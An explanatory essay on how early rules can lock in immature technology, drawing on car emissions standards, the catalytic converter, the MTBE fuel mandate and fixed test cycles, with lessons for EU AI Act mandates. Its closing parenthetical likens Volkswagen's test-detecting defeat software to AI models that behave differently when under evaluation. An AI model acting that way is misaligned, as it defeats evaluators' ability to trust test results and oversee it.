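# Early rules that freeze immature technology: lessons for AI oversight mandates

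## What does it mean for a rule to freeze a technology?

A rule freezes a technology when it keeps an older way of doing a job in use, or keeps a newer one out, although the newer one would do the job better. This can happen because officials base legal requirements on the technology that exists when they write them, and the requirements stay the same until somebody changes them, while engineers keep inventing. Such requirements may set how much pollution a car may emit, which radio system a mobile phone network may use, or what evidence a manufacturer needs before it can sell a pacemaker. The best-known claims that rules froze a technology concern car emissions, telecommunications and medical devices, though some hold up better than others. The first laws on artificial intelligence have revived the worry.

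### Design standards, performance standards and the ground between

A design standard specifies which device, method or configuration a firm must use. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives cars as an example. A performance standard might require every car built after a given year to stay below an emissions limit, while a design standard might require those cars to carry a specific type of catalytic converter, a device that makes exhaust gases less toxic.

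A technology-forcing rule requires a result that no available technology can yet deliver, so that firms have to do the research themselves. Such a rule is usually written as a performance standard, but it can end up working like a design standard. If only one method achieves the required result before the deadline, every firm adopts that method, even though the rule never mentions it.

The line between performance standards and design standards is blurred, as an American air-bag lawsuit shows. In 1981 Patricia Wood was riding in a Chevrolet Blazer without her seat belt on when it hit a tree, and her injuries left her quadriplegic. She sued General Motors, claiming that a car with seat belts but no air bags was defective. Her lawyers argued, among other things, that her claim could not conflict with federal safety rules, because the federal agency may issue only performance standards, whereas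 a lawsuit over a defective design creates a design standard. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988), the majority in the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the distinction but said it did not settle the matter. The judges observed that a rule that a driver must be able to see in the dark is "not very different" from a rule that a vehicle must have lights.

The rule in Wood's case was a hybrid of a performance standard and a design standard. Federal standard 208, on crash protection, gave the makers of vehicles like the Blazer three ways to comply, two of which involved passive restraints, devices such as air bags that work without any action by the occupant. Manufacturers could fit passive restraints that protected people in frontal and angled collisions. They could combine passive protection in head-on crashes with seat belts. Or they could fit lap and shoulder belts with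 a warning system, as General Motors did. The judges concluded that the standard had taken on elements of a design standard by accepting a named device as sufficient.

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, reported much the same view from a workshop of regulators and academics. Rules fall on a spectrum between pure design and pure performance standards, depending on how much discretion the firm keeps. A regulator can tell a railway to stop the plants beside its track from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet away. Both rules set a result, but the second leaves the railway far less to decide. A performance standard for a single pump in an industrial process may leave the firm almost no discretion. A broad safety target for a nuclear plant becomes a narrow rule if the regulator insists on one modelling method for proving compliance.

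Montgomery and colleagues find the court's remark about lights a little unimaginative, since adding an infrared system to a vehicle may one day cost less than fitting lights. I think this is the most useful point anyone has drawn from the example, because it identifies when the difference between the two rules would start to matter.

As long as lights are the only practical way to see at night, the two rules cover the same cars, and nobody drafting them in the 1960s would have had much reason to prefer one to the other. The rules start to cover different cars once there is another practical way to see at night.

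### Four ways to freeze

The most obvious way for a rule to freeze a technology is to require a specific device. If the law requires lights, a manufacturer whose infrared system serves the driver better must still install lights.

A rule can also fix the test that firms must pass. Montgomery and colleagues use David Hemenway's 1980 division of every performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test that shows whether a firm has met them. The words may age slowly, but the test is itself a technology, with its own instruments and assumptions about the product being tested. A new type of product may deliver the result and fail the test, or pass the test without delivering the result. Tests can also become more complicated. In Coglianese's later account of American limits on nitrogen oxides from engines, which Montgomery and colleagues quote, the regulator let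 manufacturers choose how to cut emissions but spent decades adding instructions on how to measure them, until manufacturers needed teams of engineers to follow the procedure.

A rule that presupposes a component or a human role is harder to spot. Even the performance version of the court's example assumes a driver who can see, and a vehicle that steers itself by radar has no driver. Someone could write such a rule without opposing driverless vehicles, simply by assuming that every vehicle has a driver. The belts-only option in standard 208 similarly assumes that passengers will buckle up when the warning goes off, but Wood had not buckled her belt.

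Rules can also freeze a technology by measuring new products against an old one. Some design standards include what Coglianese and colleagues call equivalency clauses, which let a firm use a different design if it can show comparable performance. These clauses loosen the rule, but new products are still judged against the old design. A firm will struggle to show equivalence for a product that does the old job slightly worse but does something valuable the old one didn't.

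This would matter little if regulators revised their rules promptly. Regulatory ossification is the tendency of rules to stay unchanged because changing them is slow, costly or legally risky. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes the idea from the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who argued in 1992 that accumulated procedures, analyses and outside reviews had made American agencies reluctant to reopen their own rules. Scholars dispute how common the problem is.

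### Lock-in, or why repeal may not be enough

A frozen technology can outlast the rule that froze it. Lock-in means that a technology stays in use because switching is difficult or expensive, even when a better one exists. Much of this difficulty and expense usually comes from the installed base, meaning the equipment, skills and users that already depend on the technology.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) made famous among economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The inventor of an early typewriter rearranged the letters to stop its typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other mechanisms had removed that problem, but the layout still spread because touch typists had learned it. David named three conditions for this outcome: the parts of the system, here the keyboard and the typist's memory, had to fit one another; each new user made the system cheaper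 for the rest; and the investment in training was hard to undo. Changing keyboards cost less than retraining typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

QWERTY is weak evidence of harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to the rival Dvorak layout, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, count its supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article spread. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reviews the dispute and offers railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as another example. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Most engineers later preferred a broader gauge, but new lines had to connect with old ones, and Stephenson's gauge is now used on more than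 half of the world's railway routes.

David did not blame the state for QWERTY, and the need to connect railway lines explains much of the spread of Stephenson's gauge. Lock-in can happen without a regulator, so anyone who blames a rule for it has to ask what would have happened without the rule. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that small events can be enough to cause it. On an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road, a chance lead for one side draws in everyone else, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse it. Puffert reprints a payoff table in which Arthur took the argument further. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. After 90 adoptions, the payoff would be 19 from A or 31 from B. Each adopter considers only the current payoff, so each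 picks A and nobody adopts B.

A mandate can produce the same outcome even where buyers would have picked the better product on their own. Suppose two devices do the same job. After manufacturers have made 10,000 units of each, A costs $100 a unit and B costs $60. Each device's unit cost falls by 20% every time its total output doubles, as workers and engineers learn. A rule now requires A until manufacturers have made 1,000,000 units of it.

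| Total units made | A, under the mandate | B, shut out at 10,000 units | B, if it had had the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| 50,000 | $60 | $60 | $36 |
| 100,000 | $48 | $60 | $29 |
| 1,000,000 | $23 | $60 | $14 |

Going from 10,000 units to 1,000,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, and 0.8 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 0.23, which gives the $23. When the legislature repeals the mandate, buyers compare A at $23 with B at $60 and keep choosing A. Their choice is sensible, but they pay $9 a unit more than they would have if B had gone down the same curve. The example assumes that B sold nowhere else in the meantime. If another country allowed B, sales there would lower its cost and gradually end the freeze.

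Puffert reports Liebowitz and Margolis's answer to stories like this, which is that an owner of B who can foresee the lower cost has every reason to sell below cost for a while and recover the money later. The figures above give this answer some force. If B's owner matched A's price of $23, and A's price stayed there, B would lose about $1.5 million before its cost fell to $23, at around 200,000 units, and would earn about $5 million over the next 800,000. But the owner has to know in advance that B's cost will fall as A's did, and has to be able to stop rivals from copying B once the losses are paid off. Puffert replies that foresight about new and unproven products is usually poor. A mandate also bars B's owner, while it lasts, from selling to the buyers it covers at any price.

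### Four tests for a frozen technology

An old rule is not necessarily harmful. Coglianese and colleagues note that a design standard may be the better choice where the risk is high and the existing technology works well. Four questions help to distinguish harmful rules from harmless ones: whether the rule named or presupposed a technology, whether a better one was available, whether the rule delayed the better one, and how long it took to revise the rule.

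Standard 208, as the First Circuit described it, is a mixed case. It named a technology, since belts alone were enough to comply, and regulators, courts and Congress had fought for most of two decades over whether air bags were better. The standard left General Motors free to fit air bags. Yet the majority held, over one dissent, that it blocked Wood's claim, because a damages award would in effect have created a Massachusetts requirement for air bags. The rule thus closed one route by which they might have arrived sooner. The part of the standard that covered the Blazer had not changed in any relevant way between 1976 and the decision in 1988. Elsewhere in the standard, however, the Department of Transportation had drastically reversed course at least twice, and Congress had reserved a chance to veto any requirement that went beyond belts.

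The same questions apply to three kinds of mandate in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The first is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training computation). This threshold is a trigger, the criterion that decides who comes under a rule, and it is also a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is meant to address. Second, developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them with standardised protocols, which could fix a particular test in place. Third, the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and to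 override or stop them. This is a human-in-the-loop requirement, a rule that a person must review, approve or be able to override an automated decision, and it assumes a human role.

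## Did car emissions rules lock in the catalytic converter?

By 1980 every new car in the United States had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a metal coating inside. People usually trace this to the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emissions limits but did not require a converter. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 1975 than 1970 models did, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than 1971 models did. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, while hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form smog.

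Regulators translated the cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, which a car had to meet for five years or 50,000 miles. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that the Act allowed any technology and that nobody knew in 1970 how manufacturers would achieve the cuts. Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor in the Senate, was ready to ask industries for "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

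The emissions rules were formally a technology-forcing performance standard, but the industry quickly converged on the catalytic converter. No 1974 model had one, while more than four in five 1975 models did. The deadlines, the fuel rules and the limits themselves all pushed manufacturers towards it.

### Deadlines and unleaded fuel

While California's exhaust limits were loose, carmakers met them without catalytic converters, even though the technology had a head start. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes a 1957 report in which the car industry's own researchers called oxidising catalysts the most promising way to clean up hydrocarbons. In 1964 California certified four exhaust devices as practical and affordable, three of them catalysts from outside suppliers. The car companies had told the state that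 they could fit nothing before the 1967 model year, but they then found that they could meet the limits a year earlier by adjusting carburettors and ignition timing, in most cases with an added air pump. Chrysler's version cost less than the suppliers' devices, and the others cost about the same.

The 1970 Act made the limits ten times tighter. Manufacturers won several delays, so the limits that actually applied came down in steps. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, list them in grams per mile:

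| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Original goal of the Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The deadline favoured anything a manufacturer could add to an existing car. The Act became law on the last day of 1970, and 1975 models would reach showrooms in the autumn of 1974, about 45 months later. Ford said it needed 44 to 60 months for a significant design change. A new kind of engine meant redesigning every engine in a company's range, whereas a converter could go onto the exhaust pipes of existing engines.

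A deadline has this effect only if firms believe it will hold. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report an argument by David Gerard and Lester Lave that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more credible than the agency in charge of air bags, because the EPA needed an Act of Congress to postpone its deadlines. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the EPA could grant a one-year extension by itself and did so in 1973, after a court told it to hear the manufacturers again. But it replaced the postponed limits with interim ones that, according to Dexter, it set to strongly encourage converters, though the law still named no device.

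Refiners added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, but it ruined the converter's catalyst. Engelhard, a metals company that made catalysts, announced in 1972 that it had run a converter for 50,000 miles and still met the 1975 limits. Ford objected that the test had used lead-free gasoline and a special oil, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975. The EPA addressed the gasoline problem by ordering larger filling stations to sell an unleaded grade from July 1974, and refiners removed the rest of the lead between 1975 and 1992.

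Without that order, the converter might have faced the same problem as the Dvorak keyboard. Filling stations had little reason to install unleaded pumps before cars needed them, and manufacturers could not sell those cars before the pumps existed. The order therefore helped the converter in particular, but it did not handicap other devices, because engines without catalysts could also burn unleaded gasoline. Lead is also toxic, so there was a good reason to remove it regardless of the converter.

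The interim limits left firms some choice. Chrysler put converters on 75% of its 1975 cars, Ford on 70% and American Motors, whose cars were mostly light, on about a third. General Motors put them on every car, including small ones that could have complied without them, so the law only partly explains its decision. One observer estimated that the company had spent about $215 million developing converters, and its executives told Congress that converters would pay for themselves in fuel savings, because engineers no longer had to detune the engine to clean up its exhaust.

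### The 14.7 window

The need to remove nitrogen oxides narrowed the choice much further. The converters of 1975 were oxidation catalysts, which combine carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with oxygen to make carbon dioxide and water. Removing nitrogen oxides requires the opposite reaction, which takes the oxygen away and leaves nitrogen. A three-way converter, whose coating includes the metal rhodium, does both at once by using oxygen from the nitrogen oxides to oxidize the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

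A three-way catalytic converter can remove carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides together only if the engine burns about 14.7 pounds of air with each pound of gasoline, which is just enough air to burn all the fuel. (Dexter gives 14.5.) If the mixture has more air than that, it is lean, and the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with spare oxygen in the exhaust while the nitrogen oxides escape. If it has less air, it is rich, and carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons escape instead. Carburettors of the early 1970s could not hold the mixture steady enough. Volvo, Saab, Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch solved the problem by putting an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, and a small computer used its signal to add or withhold fuel.

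This chemistry worked against lean-burn engines. Chrysler was developing one that ran at an air-fuel ratio of 18 to 1, about 22% more air than the converter needed. It produced little carbon monoxide and few hydrocarbons, saved fuel, and could meet the 1975 limits without a catalyst. But it could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits, and a three-way converter could not remove the remainder because lean exhaust always contains spare oxygen. A strict enough nitrogen oxide limit therefore ruled out lean burn, with or without a converter, even though the rule did not refer to either technology.

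Chrysler asked Congress to hold the nitrogen oxide limit at 3.1 grams per mile, and said that freezing the limits through 1979 could create new opportunities for lean-burn engines. Congress did not act on the request in 1975. Chrysler delayed its lean-burn cars by some months and cut the planned number from 200,000 to 65,000. Dexter cites a newspaper report that some industry observers blamed the regulatory climate more than technical trouble.

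Early in 1975, General Motors' head of environmental affairs described the three-way converter as "a theoretical possibility". In tests that California published in June 1976, Volvo's three-way system emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. The car met all the original goals of the 1970 Act, which American manufacturers were calling impossible. It also used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models of the same year, because it no longer needed the devices that had been hampering the engine.

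The system had critics. It relied on expensive fuel injection, had been tried only on four-cylinder engines, and used a sensor that lasted 15,000 miles, although the rules expected major equipment to last 50,000. Dexter infers that the EPA decided not to count the sensor as major equipment. If so, a minor administrative ruling helped one technology a good deal. By 1981, 69% of new cars fell into the National Research Council's category for three-way catalysts and fuel injection, and the rest had oxidation catalysts.

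### Honda's way round the converter

Honda had already shown that the 1975 limits, at least, could be met without a converter. Its CVCC (Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion) engine had two chambers per cylinder. A spark lit a rich mixture in the small chamber, and the flame shot into the main chamber, where it ignited a mixture too lean to burn reliably by itself. The overall air-fuel ratio was about 20 to 1. In December 1972 the CVCC became the first engine to pass the EPA's test for the original 1975 limits. Ford, Chrysler and Toyota licensed it from Honda.

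*The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006) gives several reasons why Honda's engine still lost to the catalytic converter. The engine had passed the test only narrowly, after delicate tuning. It was short of power and, by the paper's account, used too much fuel, although Dexter counts it among the efficient engines of its day. Honda made only small cars and had few engines to convert, but the change was slower, riskier and more expensive for a company with a dozen engine sizes. Above all, the engine could not cut nitrogen oxides by 90%. Honda later moved to converters too.

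The best argument in this episode for leaving the method open is that the National Academy of Sciences favored the wrong technology in 1973. It praised Honda's CVCC engine, recommended it to other manufacturers and called the catalytic converter the worst option for cost, fuel economy, maintenance and durability. If Congress had asked the Academy which device to require, the law would probably have named the CVCC, and the three-way converter would have needed a change in the law to reach the market.

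Japan offers a rough comparison. It adopted limits equivalent to America's in 1972 and faced the same complaints from manufacturers, but it kept to a nitrogen oxides limit of 0.25 grams per kilometre from 1978. That is 0.4 grams per mile, the Act's original goal, which new cars across the United States did not have to meet until 1994. Toyota and Nissan both put three-way converters on sale in the summer of 1977. Zhu and colleagues argue that Honda's engine, though it lost, helped bring this about. Left-wing city governments and the press took the engine as proof that the large manufacturers were stalling, and after a change of prime minister in December 1974 the government refused any further delay.

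The United States and Japan had different politics and timetables, but both ended up with the catalytic converter once they required very low nitrogen oxide emissions. Japan copied its limits from the United States, which weakens the evidence. Still, the shared outcome suggests that chemistry mattered more than the details of American rule-making in the choice of the converter.

### Patents and standards

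Rules that concentrate an industry on one device might reduce invention. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, looked for this effect in patents. They searched American patent records by keyword and patent class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant inventions, and found 2,098 successful applications by firms for car emissions technology between 1970 and 1998. They measured the rules' strictness by official estimates of the cost of emissions equipment per car, either in the previous year or averaged over the previous three. For each of seven periods, they tested whether higher costs went with more patents, controlling for patenting in car technology generally.

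The link was positive and statistically significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress enacted its two most demanding sets of limits. It was stronger in the earlier period and held for both car manufacturers and their suppliers. In 1978–81 it turned weakly negative, perhaps because Congress had just postponed the full cuts or because manufacturers had already invented what they needed. Once the researchers allowed for foreign patenting, American firms outpaced foreign ones only in the early 1970s.

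The study is decent evidence that a performance standard can prompt invention, but it cannot show that the rules did no harm to rival technologies. The search terms included "catalytic converter" and "catalysts", and the patent classes came from earlier work on converters, so the sample leans towards the technology that won. An abandoned lean-burn project would hardly appear in it. Lee and colleagues also say that they do not know whether the extra research displaced other research. The study measures strictness by the cost of the equipment that firms installed, so the measure partly reflects the technology they chose.

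After the mid-1970s, patenting fell below fifty applications a year and stayed there until the late 1980s. The federal limits barely changed from 1981 until the early 1990s. Once firms could meet the limits, they had little legal reason to do better. Even a performance standard can allow technology to stagnate if nobody tightens it.

The National Research Council gives a similar account but puts more emphasis on how emissions technology and standards evolved together over the long run. In its account, emissions limits led carmakers to adopt the oxidation catalyst, which required unleaded fuel. Tighter limits then led to the three-way converter and its electronics, and their success made still tighter limits possible. New cars in good working order came to emit 95–99% less than 1967 models. The council accepts that performance standards typically lead firms to a particular class of hardware.

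### Is the converter a freeze?

The 1970 Act did not name the converter, but later rules were increasingly written for cars that had one. Diagnostic systems that became compulsory in the mid-1990s had to monitor the converter, which in practice meant a second oxygen sensor behind it. The EPA then ordered refiners to cut sulphur in gasoline to an average of 30 parts per million by 2006, largely because sulphur impairs catalysts. By then it was difficult to separate the performance standard from a design standard.

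Finding a better technology that the rules kept out is much harder. Honda's and Chrysler's engines were better only for someone willing to accept more nitrogen oxides in return for other advantages, such as a simpler exhaust or, in Chrysler's case, lower fuel use. Congress had decided against that trade-off. Chrysler disagreed, and others may too, but a rule that excludes a product for failing to deliver the required result does not freeze technology in the sense that matters here.

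Direct injection, which sprays fuel straight into the cylinder, is the strongest candidate for a harmful delay. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, recounts that Ford tried it in the late 1970s in a system called PROCO and gave up when it could not meet the tightening limits. Engineers needed well over another decade to make it work. Looser limits might have brought it to market sooner, with real fuel savings, but nobody can be sure, and it eventually reached the market under much stricter limits than the ones that had stopped Ford.

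The rules also changed often. The EPA or Congress altered the timetable or the limits in 1973, 1974, 1975 and 1977, mostly to relax them, and tightened the limits in 1990 and 1999. The rules changed little in the decade after 1981. Cars could also meet the limits without a converter. An electric car, for example, has no exhaust and so meets any limit in grams per mile. The converter is best described as a de facto standard that the rules did much to establish, rather than a technology they froze in place.

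### Two per cent oxygen

Once lead was removed from gasoline, refiners needed another way to raise its octane rating, which measures resistance to knocking. One substitute was MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), which American refiners began adding in 1979. Congress greatly expanded the market for it in 1990.

The Clean Air Act amendments of that year required cleaner "reformulated" gasoline in the smoggiest cities starting in 1995. Congress set a performance standard for reducing smog-forming and toxic emissions, but it also regulated the fuel's composition by requiring at least 2% oxygen by weight. Ordinary gasoline contains practically no oxygen, so refiners had to add an oxygenate, a compound that contains it. The two practical choices were MTBE and ethanol, which in the United States comes mostly from corn.

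The reasoning was that oxygen in the fuel helps it burn completely, which is true in an old car with a carburettor. MTBE is about 18% oxygen by weight, so 2% oxygen takes about 11% MTBE, which lowers the ideal air-fuel ratio from 14.7 to roughly 14.4. A carburettor that keeps supplying the old ratio then runs about 2% lean, and the engine produces less carbon monoxide. In a car with a three-way converter, a sensor detects the extra oxygen and a computer adds fuel to restore the balance, so most of the gain disappears. Nearly all new cars had such systems by 1990, so Congress was writing a rule for older cars that were already being replaced.

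Senators from corn states had expected ethanol to benefit. But ethanol picks up water in pipelines and makes summer gasoline evaporate more readily. Refiners could blend MTBE into gasoline at the refinery and ship the mixture by pipeline. In 1994 the EPA tried to reserve 30% of the oxygenate in reformulated gasoline for renewable sources, in effect for ethanol, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule the next year. MTBE ended up in more than four-fifths of reformulated gasoline.

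MTBE dissolves easily in water, moves through soil faster than the rest of gasoline and breaks down slowly, and people can taste it at a few dozen parts per billion. Underground tanks at filling stations had always leaked, but MTBE made the contamination spread much further. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, shut wells that had supplied about half of its drinking water. In 1999 an expert panel convened by the EPA reported detectable MTBE in 5–10% of drinking water supplies in the areas that used the most oxygenate, usually at levels too low to threaten health. It recommended that Congress drop the oxygen requirement and that refiners use far less MTBE. Another committee of the National Research Council found that year that the oxygen did little to reduce smog.

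California tried to get out of the oxygen requirement earlier. In March 1999 its governor ordered MTBE out of the state's gasoline by the end of 2002 and asked the EPA for a waiver. Refiners could meet the state's own strict emissions rules without any oxygenate, and some were already selling such gasoline in areas where the federal mandate did not apply. But Congress had allowed a waiver only where the oxygen interfered with meeting air quality standards, so polluted wells were not grounds for one. The EPA refused in 2001, and refused again in 2005 after a court sent the question back. Meanwhile the governor had postponed the ban by a year, because without a waiver refiners could replace MTBE only by bringing in ethanol from the Midwest.

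This case passes all four tests for a freeze. The law required a specific ingredient in gasoline, although a better gasoline could meet the same emissions targets without it. The mandate kept that gasoline out of the cities it covered, even after one state asked in writing to use it. Congress repealed the requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, fifteen years after enacting it and six years after an EPA panel recommended repeal. The repeal took effect nationwide in 2006.

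The mandate made MTBE about a tenth of the gasoline in places where refiners would otherwise have used less or none, but it was not to blame for every polluted well. Refiners were using MTBE for octane before 1990 and would have continued, and sounder tanks would have contained much of it. The 2005 law that repealed the mandate also limited refiners' choice by requiring them to blend rising volumes of renewable fuel, beginning with 4 billion gallons in 2006. Nearly all of it was ethanol.

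## What happened when the emissions test itself was fixed?

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let carmakers choose how to clean up exhaust but left the EPA to choose how to measure emissions. A car pollutes more when its engine is cold, when it accelerates hard and when it climbs a hill, so the same car can meet a grams-per-mile limit on one trip and far exceed it on the next. The regulator therefore has to test every car on the same trip, and the standard works only as well as that trip represents real driving.

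### Half an hour on the rollers

The test takes place in a laboratory. A technician parks the car with its driven wheels on a dynamometer, a set of rollers whose resistance imitates the car's weight and the drag of air and tyres. A driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed schedule that gives the speed for every second. A pump draws diluted exhaust into bags, and the laboratory calculates grams of pollutant per mile from their contents. Two laboratories testing the same car can expect similar results, which would be difficult on a public road because of traffic and weather.

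The American cycle of the 1970s, known as FTP-75 (for Federal Test Procedure), imitates a trip across a city. The driver starts a cold car and drives for about 23 minutes, switches it off for ten minutes, then restarts it and repeats the first eight and a half minutes. DieselNet, an engineering reference site, lists the cycle's top speed as 56.7 mph. Europe's NEDC (New European Driving Cycle) consisted of four identical rounds of slow town driving and one faster stretch. The last two rows of the table show cycles that regulators introduced later.

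| Driving cycle | Where and when | Minutes of driving | Miles | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-75 | US, from the 1970s | 31 | 11.0 | 21 mph | 57 mph |
| NEDC | Europe, until 2017–18 | 20 | 6.8 | 21 mph | 75 mph |
| US06 | US, in addition, from 2000 models | 10 | 8.0 | 48 mph | 80 mph |
| WLTP | Europe, from 2017 | 30 | 14.5 | 29 mph | 82 mph |

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to make its emissions test reflect how people actually drove. The agency, the carmakers and California recorded real driving in four cities in 1992. The EPA's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995) gives the results. Nearly 13% of driving time fell outside the range of speeds and accelerations in the test cycle. Drivers spent about 7% of their time above 60 mph, and one reached 95.5 mph.

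The test also covered only restarts after ten minutes and starts after a night's rest, but nearly 40% of stops in Baltimore lasted between ten minutes and two hours. The EPA suspected that these stops mattered because a catalyst cools much faster than an engine. The test had no hills or trailers. It simulated air conditioning by increasing the resistance of the rollers by a percentage, so the added load was smallest at low speeds, where a real air conditioner takes the largest share of the engine's power.

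Manufacturers had little reason to control emissions in conditions that the test skipped. The EPA thought they had probably not calibrated their engines for hard acceleration, and it expected most of them to fix this with simple changes to settings, using hardware the cars already had. In its *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996), the EPA estimated that better tests would cut hydrocarbons from cars and light trucks by 2%, carbon monoxide by 11% and nitrogen oxides by 9%. These reductions were modest compared with the 90% cuts that Congress had demanded in 1970.

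### Europe's growing gap

Europe's test did more harm, because the European Union used it to regulate carbon dioxide. A catalytic converter cannot remove carbon dioxide, so cars have to burn less fuel, and small savings in the laboratory are valuable to carmakers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has published a series of reports comparing cars' official figures with their emissions on the road. The sixth, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), used data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from websites where drivers log their fuel, company fuel cards, magazine road tests and a German household survey. Cars new in 2001 emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figures, and cars new in 2017 emitted 39% more.

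The growing gap between test and road emissions accounted for most of the apparent progress. The EU set mandatory limits in 2009, and the official average for new cars fell 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. When Tietge and colleagues corrected the averages with German drivers' fuel logs, the drop was only about 10%, from 182 to 163 grams.

Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but the German household survey, which aims to represent the whole population, gave similar results. A constant bias would also not produce a rising trend. In the series, the gap also jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, which is hard to explain by changes in how people drive.

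Some of the gap between laboratory and road results came from engineering cars for the test cycle. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car stands still, saves more fuel in the NEDC than on most real trips because the car stands still for nearly a quarter of the cycle. Hybrids also did better in the laboratory than on the road. Air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off during the test. Tietge and colleagues attribute only a small part of the gap to technologies like these.

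Most of the gap between official and real-world emissions came from the way manufacturers ran the test. The rules let them start with a fully charged battery, for example, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite estimated that such allowances accounted for more than half of the gap. Another attributed over a third to the road load, the resistance setting for the test rollers. Manufacturers supplied this number, and independent laboratories that measured it got higher values.

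These shares come from separate studies, so they should not be added together. A 2017 review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, put the contribution of margins in the certification procedure lower, at 10 to 20 points of a gap of about 40. Some favourable road-load figures may have been unlawful, but manufacturers did not need to cheat to produce most of the gap. A manufacturer that declared realistic figures had to spend more to reach the same target.

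The gap stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met that year's target two years early and may also have run out of flexibilities to use.

### Engines that met the limit only in the laboratory

When a test is fixed and public, firms learn to design for it. Most of the European gap came from firms doing this more or less within the rules, but a firm that knows every second of the test in advance can also program a car to behave differently outside it. American law bans defeat devices, which bypass or disable a required part of a car's emission controls. In 1995 General Motors paid $45 million to settle a case over about 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, a condition the federal test simulated poorly.

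Three years later, seven manufacturers that together made 95% of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States settled a much bigger case. Truck engines had their own 20-minute test, which imitated stop-and-go city driving, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. At highway speeds, the engines' computers switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that the companies had sold about 1.3 million such engines, and that the engines' excess emissions in 1998 equalled those of 65 million extra cars. The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties.

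The companies denied breaking the law. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us': Engine Makers Say Agency Knew About Test*, they argued that the EPA had known for years how their engine controls worked and had approved the test procedure. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions office, replied that the agency found out only in 1997, after one company's engine failed a test and staff began measuring trucks on the road. No court decided who was right. The companies said a long legal fight would cost too much, and one accused the EPA of threatening to withhold the certificates they needed to sell engines in 1999. The case shows how hard it can be to separate cheating from tuning, because customers want engines that save fuel on the highway.

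Volkswagen's case was clearer, because its software looked for the test itself. From signals such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, it worked out whether the car was on a dynamometer, and it ran the emission controls fully only if so. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 American diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The regulators' routine checks on used cars could not reveal this, since they relied on the same cycles. (Evaluators of AI now have a similar worry about models that behave differently under test.)

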